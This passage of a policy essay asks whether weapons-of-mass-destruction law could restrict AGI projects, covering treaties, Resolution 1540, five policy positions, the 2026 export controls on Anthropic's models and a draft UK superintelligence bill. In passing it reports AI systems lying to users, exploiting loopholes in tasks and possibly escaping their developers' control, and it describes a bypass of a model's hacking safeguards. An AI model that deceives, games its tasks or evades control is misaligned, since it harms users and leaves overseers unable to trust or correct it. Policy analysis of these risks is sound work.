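# Controlling AI Development Like Weapons of Mass Destruction: Can Funding and Signs of Credible Effort Identify the Projects to Restrict?

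## The proposal and the weapons controls it copies

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The law controls them from the preparation stage onward, so someone who buys the ingredients of a nerve agent, or pays for them, can commit a crime long before any weapon exists. Some people want governments to apply the same approach to attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans across most of them. The state would look for projects with that aim, cut off their money and stop them before they succeed. Officials would need to tell real attempts from empty boasts, and the obvious evidence is the money a project has raised and the equipment and staff it has paid for.

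The comparison with weapons predates the superintelligence bills introduced in 2026. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher, raised it in a December 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why don't governments seem to mind*. Several technology companies were by then openly working on AGI. Gooen wrote that a firm far ahead of its rivals might use AGI to write bots that talk people into almost anything, break into government weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy, and disrupt other efforts to build AGI. He noted that governments treated these companies like any other exciting AI business, though a company that announced "We're building a private nuclear arsenal" would surely draw the state's attention. He guessed that governments took the AGI companies' claims for "overconfident marketing-speak".

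Jackson Wagner, commenting under Gooen's post, pointed out that governments also seemed relaxed about other ambitious projects. SpaceX had a fairly credible plan to colonise another planet, cryptocurrency projects were meant to replace state money, and fusion companies had together raised billions of dollars on the promise of almost free energy. A commenter named Taymon replied that officials were sensibly watching the effects these ventures already had, such as tax evasion through cryptocurrency, and discounting their grand aims, which usually come to nothing. Taymon suspected that fusion's long record of failure had left people unwilling to look foolish by believing in it again. The fusion case is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use fundraising as a test, since billions of dollars had not persuaded governments that the companies would succeed.

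Another commenter, aogara, took DeepMind's valuation of only $400 million in 2014 as a sign that investors did not expect a machine that would transform the economy. A week later aogara offered a counterexample. Anthropic had raised $124 million with few staff and no public product, which looked like a bet on extraordinary progress in AI. Gooen was less sure, believing that most of that money came from people close to effective altruism, who already took AGI seriously. Gooen added that companies such as OpenAI seemed to find that talk of AGI helped them attract staff and probably money. The funding round could therefore be evidence of a serious project, or only of good marketing and a few wealthy funders who already believed in AGI.

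Other replies concerned what a worried official could have done. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, predicted that governments would take notice as the technology got closer, just as they had with nuclear energy and cryptography. Belfield also put transformative AI several decades away, which now looks much too long. David Manheim argued that agencies that did notice could do little, because the FBI can enforce only existing laws and the Department of Defense must not appear to meddle in domestic business. Manheim thought this restraint was part of what separates a liberal state from a dictatorship. If that is right, a worried agency could not have stopped a lawful company unless a legislature had first made the attempt unlawful.

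In March 2024, TsviBT asked what such a law might contain in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), posted on LessWrong, another forum for discussion of AI risk. The question was about research aimed at making things more capable in general than humanity, so TsviBT set aside chip export rules, inspections of computing clusters and tests for commercial systems, which slow AI in general. TsviBT offered three candidate offences: writing an AGI, paying someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one, and conspiring to write one. TsviBT had asked five to ten people, some of them with a knowledge of policy, and none had ever considered the matter. TsviBT argued that a ban would slow researchers down even if they could physically evade it, because they generally want to publish and to have their society's approval.

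TsviBT's model was an imaginary company, Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc., which hires nuclear scientists with the express goal of blowing up a city. The police would presumably close it well before it smuggled any uranium, even if the staff said they had only done theoretical mathematics on a whiteboard. The example supports the proposal less than it seems to, because a plan to blow up a city is a conspiracy to murder whatever the means, while an AGI company plans to sell software. The proposal needs a law that makes building AGI itself a crime, so that a prosecutor does not have to prove any further harmful purpose. Weapons law contains rules of this kind.

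### How the law controls weapons of mass destruction

Most of the weapons controls that the proposal copies come from three treaties and one UN Security Council resolution. Together, they provide five kinds of control: a prohibition, restrictions on scarce materials, inspections, criminal laws that cover attempts and assistance, and controls on financing.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the plainest example of prohibition. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it came into force in March 1975, has 189 parties, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of WMD. The overview quotes its members' undertaking "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons. Because the ban covers development, a state can break the treaty through laboratory work, years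 before it has a usable weapon. The ban also depends on purpose. A laboratory may hold a dangerous microbe for vaccine research, but holding the same microbe is unlawful when no peaceful use can explain the type or quantity. The convention has no inspectorate to check compliance, but a member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the Security Council to investigate.

Chemical weapons law also restricts materials. Chemical weapons such as nerve agents are made from precursors, which the law controls even though many have legitimate uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes but is one step from mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts toxic chemicals and precursors into three schedules, with the strictest rules for those that have the least use outside weapons. A checklist for legislators from the OPCW, the organisation in The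 Hague that administers the convention, includes a legal definition of precursors and a duty to report transfers of chemicals on each schedule. Factories that make scheduled chemicals must also submit to OPCW inspection, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, India's national authority. The treaty thus allows most of the chemical industry to keep operating but requires it to keep records.

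The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the fullest example of inspection. Aaron Scher summarised its bargain in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty that would also include inspections. States that have nuclear weapons keep them, and the others go without but may use nuclear power in return. States without the weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the declaration, and leave cameras and seals so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved it. How fast the checks must be depends on how quickly a cheating state could make a bomb. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect within a month the loss of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount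 from which a state might make one nuclear device.

This takes a lot of work. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals, and used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024 it visited over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

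Nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors having access, and Iran shows what happens when they don't. The IAEA (2025) concluded, some two decades later, that three Iranian sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. After the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of them, as AP reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). War stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February 2026. By June the IAEA (2026) had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and its director general told the board that the agency had lost track of the material at the bombed sites. A joint statement to the same board, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), put the highly enriched uranium that the agency could not verify at 440 kilograms,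 many times a significant quantity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel are among the countries outside it, as Geo News noted in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Those talks were the treaty's third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

Treaties bind states rather than individuals or companies, so Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as set out on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to pass criminal laws against the forbidden activities. These laws must cover companies as well as people and apply to the country's citizens abroad, so a chemist who joins a nerve agent programme overseas can face trial at home. The treaty also forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what it bans, and the criminal laws extend that rule to individuals.

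### Resolution 1540

The text closest to the AI proposal is *Resolution 1540* (2004), which came out of a scandal about a private network. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and he confessed publicly in February 2004, according to the Acronym Institute's account of the resolution. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution on 28 April that year. Paragraph 2 requires every state to pass and enforce laws prohibiting any "non-State actor" from developing, making, obtaining, possessing, transporting, transferring or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The laws must also forbid attempting these activities, taking part in them as an accomplice, or helping to "assist or finance them".

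Those words contain most of what the drafters of an AI ban would want to copy. In criminal law, an attempt is a real step toward a crime by someone who intends to commit it, and a court can punish it even if the person never finishes. The same sentence covers financing as well as building, so a backer who never touches the materials can also be guilty. Read literally, "attempts" applies to the whole list, so even trying to finance a weapon would be an offence. The paragraph also mentions terrorist purposes only as a special case, after "in particular", so a private company that acquired a nuclear bomb purely for display would still break the law.

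Paragraph 3 also requires states to control the funds and services behind exports of sensitive goods where these would contribute to proliferation. Officials call such support proliferation finance, and financial sanctions are one of the tools against it. In practice, private firms do much of the checking. The delivery company DHL told UN staff in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, US and EU sanctions lists, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). A similar control on AI would rely on banks and investors, and perhaps cloud providers, to do the same.

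Two of the Security Council's definitions would cause problems if a legislature copied them. A non-State actor is someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so paragraph 2 does not cover a government laboratory or a contractor working with a government's authorisation. That exception could defeat a similar rule for AI, because a state that wanted superintelligence could authorise a company to build it. The resolution also defines "related materials" by referring to treaties and national control lists that already existed. Diplomats and chemists had spent decades on those lists, and somebody would have to write equivalent ones before a resolution on AGI could use the same approach.

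Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observed that the resolution bound all UN members at once and took far less time than a treaty. However, it did not authorise force, and its effect would depend on whether states carried it out. They have done so slowly, which is a weakness in a control meant to be preventive. At least 140 states had laws against WMD proliferation by 2011, up from 65 in 2006, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011). According to a later briefing, recorded in the UN's *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, 185 members had reported on their measures and eight had not. In 2026, 22 years after the resolution was adopted, only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had export control laws, by UNODA's count, and Security Council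 members were still urging one another to fill vacancies in the resolution's group of experts.

### What goes into a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system, meaning one near the limit of what anyone can build, begins as a neural network: an enormous set of adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers feed the network trillions of fragments of text and other data. For each fragment it computes a guess at what comes next, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely. Developers then set the network tasks, from mathematics to programming, and reinforce whatever leads to success. The whole process is arithmetic, and it needs compute, the capacity of specialised chips in data centres. The unit of count is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common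 approximation for the main phase of training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of data.

Training a network with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real use, so 100,000 of them would need about 35 days. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $170 million, not including salaries, failed experiments and the later rounds of training.

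Some of these ingredients would be much easier for a government to control than others. Chips are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and a building with 100,000 of them draws well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. Money on this scale usually passes through banks and leaves records. Researchers have names and employers, and a criminal law can deter them, but it cannot remove what they know. Algorithms and data are even harder to control, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and a better algorithm reduces the number of chips the next project needs. The finished weights are a computer file, and whoever steals it needs only enough chips to run the system, not to train it.

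### What an authority would have to do

An authority enforcing such a control would first have to decide whether AI is enough like a weapon for any of these methods to apply, and if so, which ones. It would then have to define the offence in terms that developers, investors and judges could all apply, including the point at which ordinary research becomes an attempt.

Only then could it start to look for offenders. It would have to decide what to infer from funding, and whether a certain sum should create legal duties or only prompt a closer look. It would have to distinguish credible projects, which have a realistic chance of producing the forbidden AI whatever they say about themselves, from hype, where the resources and results do not support the claims. Cutting off a credible project's money would require banks, investors and other governments to cooperate. Inspectors would have to check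 declared projects and search for undeclared ones. Officials would often have to decide before they were sure, and might close a harmless company or let a dangerous one finish its work.

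## Deciding whether the weapons model fits AI

Before an authority can look for offenders, its government has to decide whether it wants this kind of control. Five approaches have serious supporters: prohibit superintelligence, deny dangerous AI only to terrorists, strengthen society's defences, build as fast as possible, or let developers agree on limits among themselves. Most of the disagreement is about whether the builders of superintelligence could control it and whether anyone could stop the technology from spreading.

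### Five positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) because it believes that the developers of superintelligence would lose control of it. Training sets a system's weights automatically, so engineers cannot write in a goal by hand or read out the one that results. Companies have not managed to stop their current systems from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in tasks, and controlling a system smarter than its makers should be far harder. If this is right, the country that builds superintelligence first would gain nothing and would suffer along with everyone else. MIRI considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of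 times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Such a ban would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They want the two powers to lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and forbids research leading towards superintelligence. They acknowledged that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments might also abuse their new powers, though MIRI's team thinks the present course carries more of that risk. They wrote that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology, but that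 superintelligence is an exception. ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants a prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share much of this fear but doubt that great powers would stop. They argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that a voluntary pause by industry would not change that. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them a monopoly of power. The paper takes from weapons law only the controls that keep dangerous technology from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track high-end chips as they track the ingredients of chemical weapons and the uranium or plutonium used in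 nuclear bombs. Developers would guard the weights of their trained models against theft. They would also screen users' requests, much as companies that make DNA to order refuse to supply known pathogens.

An authority working on this plan would investigate buyers and thieves more than developers. A famous laboratory could raise $10 billion without breaking any rule, while a shell company that ordered a few thousand chips might be investigated. Fundraising would do little to identify offenders, because terrorists do not publicize theirs. The plan also lets the great powers continue their own projects, and its only protection against the accident MIRI fears is that a rival might sabotage the project in time.

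Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can stop capable AI from spreading. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did, because hospitals and factories take years to adopt a new tool, however capable it is. They argue that nonproliferation cannot last long for a general-purpose technology, because many people already know how to build capable models and the cost of doing so keeps falling. They also think that trying would do harm, because licences and secrecy would leave a few companies in charge, and a flaw in one company's model would then affect everyone who relied on it. They would rather strengthen defences where attackers do their damage. Email filters, for example, offer better protection against AI-written phishing than the model itself can, because a model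 drafting a polite message has no information about who will send it or why.

This approach needs time because people improve their defences by trial and error, and society has to be able to survive the early mistakes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace researchers' ability to monitor it (Do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). If that happens, governments may not get the years of adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor count on.

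In his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In an extract in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said he would not stifle AI's growth because whoever wins in AI wins, the United States is well ahead of China, and the technology will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he also said the Department of Justice would watch the industry closely and law enforcement would rein it in if necessary. He repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, as The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported, and blamed them on the people who had predicted disaster from global warming.

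MIRI agrees with part of this argument, since it estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months. But MIRI and Trump disagree about what the winner gets. Trump's argument holds only if the winner keeps control of what it has built. His government has not rejected all safety measures. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an AI safety accord that he called "morally binding" but that is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

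Some developers want to set common limits themselves. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to pass a certain level of capability until they can monitor AI better. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this proposal, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argued that even an AI designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, so developers should cap how far AI may outstrip people and raise the cap as safeguards and human abilities improve. In September OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models to improve safety and security, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. If every company kept to the same limits, a cautious one would not fall behind.

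OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N fragments,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The measure would be attractive to an authority because it tests the system itself, whatever the company has raised or boasted. However, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's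 figures, which come from its internal code.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, but he wants a law rather than an agreement between companies. Diario TI reported that, on the day of OpenAI's essay, Amodei called for public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model's training as well as its release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Of the two companies' proposals, the power to block training is the closest to the weapons approach, because officials could use it before the dangerous system existed.

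### The June 2026 export controls

By then the Trump administration had used export controls, a tool of weapons control, against an AI company. These controls require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. For years the United States had applied them to AI chips and related tools, but not to foreigners' use of AI itself, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted. On 2 June 2026 the White House released an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The following week Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against use for hacking.

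Anthropic received an order on 12 June to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

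Lawyers at Mayer Brown explained the legal basis in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, with which it can tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited two powers:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
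- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both were an awkward fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreigner in the United States receives an export under the regulations only when someone "releases" technology to them, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that access gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own system on the answers.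 However, the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined expert can reverse-engineer it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

The evidence was disputed, as was the law. The letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that an official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent the department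 twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They requested the evidence behind the order and asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what would persuade officials to restore access.

On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered in the meantime, a side effect of the kind that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. Four days later the department withdrew the controls altogether. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department said it could bring the restrictions back. On the day it lifted them,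 CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' abilities to nuclear weapons.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not needed review by other agencies. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

The episode shows how quickly a government can act against a company within its reach, since a single letter took a product away from hundreds of millions of people on the day it arrived. But the order applied to finished models, so officials could argue about what tests had revealed. It did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger model, and its legal grounds did not depend on the company's funding or how many chips it owned. An authority that wanted to stop an unfinished project would have no model to test.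 It would have to rely on indirect evidence such as funding and chip counts, and would find the representatives' questions even harder to answer.

### How AI compares with what existing controls cover

Nobody can lawfully sell a nerve agent as a weapon, so prohibiting one costs industry little. AI has an enormous market, and a ban would stop some of the world's largest companies from doing what their investors are paying for. In this respect AI is more like carbon emissions, which come from activities that people value. The history of climate policy should worry supporters of a ban, since Trump has twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement on limiting warming (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). But AI differs from emissions in a way that helps their case, because closing a single power station barely affects the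 climate, whereas if MIRI is right, a single successful AI project could kill everyone. An authority would therefore have good reason to search for every large project, as it would for a secret bomb programme.

Many materials that weapons law controls also have civilian uses. Nuclear inspectors can distinguish the two uses by measuring enrichment, because most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less and a bomb generally needs about 90%. Under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, what is allowed depends on purpose instead. AI has no agreed equivalent of the enrichment figure, although OpenAI hopes that perplexity could become one. Judging purpose does little to prevent the danger MIRI describes, since a company that only wants to cure cancer could still lose control of what it builds. Even with misuse, purpose is hard to see from outside. For example, a program's owner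 and an attacker could both make the request at the centre of the June dispute, which was to find and fix the flaws in a program.

AI chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material because they are scarce and hard to hide in large numbers, and both MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues base their controls on them. But the resemblance weakens over time, because physics sets the minimum amount of uranium in a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 (100,000 ÷ 3³) in three years. The authority would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would cover more universities and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, which means policing ideas as well as equipment.

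A finished AI system is more like a pathogen than like uranium, because a thief can make more of what he stole. Weights may be even harder to contain than a microbe, since copying a file doesn't take the laboratory skill needed to grow and spread one. The best practical argument for acting against attempts is that no government can recall a file from thousands of computers. But this also limits what a new ban could achieve, because developers have already published the weights of capable systems, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For those systems, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that only defence is left.

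Governments had also seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities before they negotiated controls, and even then the Non-Proliferation Treaty only came into force 25 years after Hiroshima. Nobody has seen what superintelligence would do, so supporters of a ban rely mainly on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cited a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. These figures are judgements that the experts cannot check against past cases. Climate scientists had decades of temperature records and still could not convince Trump. States have occasionally banned a weapon before its first use in battle, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, but no large industry depended on those lasers.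 There is better evidence for lesser dangers such as hacking, but these are reasons to keep AI from criminals and do not by themselves justify prohibiting superintelligence.

The remaining difference is what the owner gains. Nuclear weapons deter attack, so states want them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to let five countries keep theirs. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would escape its owner's control, a ban on it ought to be easier to sustain, because cheating would bring no reward. Contagious pathogens are the closest precedent, since an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. Despite this risk, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibited it.

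A state might be more tempted to cheat on AI, because systems just short of the dangerous level would probably be the most useful and nobody knows where that level is. One country's controls can also encourage others to build their own AI. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" after the June order, and saw it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI.

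Whether to use the weapons model therefore depends mostly on how likely a government thinks developers would be to lose control of superintelligence. If it finds MIRI's case convincing, the model's poor fit in other respects is a reason to design the law differently, since even a ban that some developers evaded could delay superintelligence. If it does not, controls on chips, stolen weights and misuse would address the dangers for which there is better evidence, at much lower cost. Unlike a ban, these narrower controls would not require anyone to define what counts as really trying to build superintelligence or to decide which companies are doing so.

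## Defining the offence: what counts as trying to build it

A government that chooses a ban must define an offence that a jury can apply. Lawmakers in London and Washington tried this in September 2026, with bills to prohibit superintelligence. Neither is likely to pass soon, but the drafters had to face questions that earlier proposals left open: whether a developer who never wanted superintelligence can be guilty of trying to build it, and whether someone is guilty if their method could never work.

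### Outcome, intent and precursor

The law could define the offence by outcome, forbidding anyone to make a finished system of a certain kind, such as an AI that could overpower the state. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the system can do. A laboratory test can show that a model breaks into computers, but nobody can safely test whether it would defeat an army. If the system is unfinished, the prosecutor would have to prove what it would have become, and the jury would have to choose between expert forecasts.

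If the offence is defined by intent, the prosecutor must prove that the accused wanted to build such an AI and did something towards it, but not that the AI exists. Criminal courts are used to the kinds of evidence involved, which include emails, pitches to investors, job advertisements and the testimony of colleagues. But a careful company can describe the same work as something else.

A precursor definition bases the offence on something officials can measure before superintelligence exists, such as an amount of compute or an AI's ability to hack. The prosecutor has to prove only the measurement and the defendant's responsibility for it. The legislature has already decided that this input or skill leads towards superintelligence, and if it is wrong, the law will punish harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

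### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI had published the proposed law the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The definition quoted from the bill in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) matches the one in ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The clauses and penalties described here come from the draft, and the version before Parliament could differ in its details.

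Clause 3 defines superintelligence as an AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The test is the damage an AI could do, not how intelligent it is, so a narrow but devastating hacking tool could qualify, while a harmless AI with exceptional mathematical ability would not. The verbs also set very different standards, since no current AI could neutralise the army but every successful hacker circumvents the police. A judge would probably interpret "circumvent" in light of the stronger words around it, but a company whose model can break into well-defended networks still could not be sure whether the definition covered it.

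The draft then adds three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources** (clause 4) are measurable inputs. The Home Secretary must list compute and may add others. Owning compute is not an offence, but designated suppliers have to record who their customers are, how much they use and, where known, what for.
- **Skills** (clause 5) are abilities of an AI that suggest it is getting close to superintelligence. The initial list is hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The AI must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction.
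- **Accelerants** (clause 6) are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The initial entry is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing and training AI, and people do not approve each main stage in advance.

Money would fit the definition of a resource, since it is measurable and every large project needs it. A future Home Secretary could arguably add it to the list and require investors to keep the same records as chip suppliers.

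Clause 7 contains the main offence, which a person can commit intentionally or recklessly. The intentional version covers "activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence. Clause 7(2) extends this beyond people who intend to build superintelligence by counting any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating. A company that trains a model to find security flaws, so that its customers can fix them, could therefore commit the offence even if it had never considered superintelligence. It could not plead in its defence that it meant to do good, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research.

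The reckless version of the offence is wider still. English criminal law normally treats people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk they took, a rule the House of Lords settled in *R v G* (2003). Under clause 8, failing to give the risk due consideration is enough if a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have carried on. There must also have been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else to, but the court must presume that risk whenever the work has materially improved a precursor skill. The defendant can point to extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence from arising, but precautions for controlling it afterwards do not count, which excludes much of what AI companies mean by safety work.

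An offence of recklessness would be easiest to prove against the developers who are most open about the danger. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A prosecutor could use that statement to show that the company knew of the risk. Lawyers would soon advise researchers to stop making such statements, and the authority would lose a useful source of warning.

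Clause 14 makes it a separate offence to intentionally pursue an accelerant. A laboratory could try to avoid liability by having a manager approve each stage of its automated research, however quickly, and arguing that a person had authorised the work. Human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count under the draft's rules on precursor skills, but clause 6 has no such exclusion.

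An individual guilty of the main offence could go to prison for life. UK law already sets the same maximum for developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that means as much as £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the weights, code, data and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. The same penalties apply to accelerants. Breaking the rules on precautions during training carries only a fine, at a level the Home Secretary would set. The clause that creates this fine refers to the wrong subsection.

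Employees who take part are liable along with their company. To defend themselves, they must show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Unlike Resolution 1540, the draft has no separate offence of financing, so prosecutors would have to argue that an investor facilitated the development. The draft also binds the Crown, which closes one gap in the resolution because a government laboratory would have to obey the ban too.

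The bill is unlikely to pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). A House of Commons committee has since called for a different bill that would let a regulator pause risky training (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The first of the ten weaknesses the committee lists in British safeguards is the lack of definitions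 of unacceptable harm.

### The US bill

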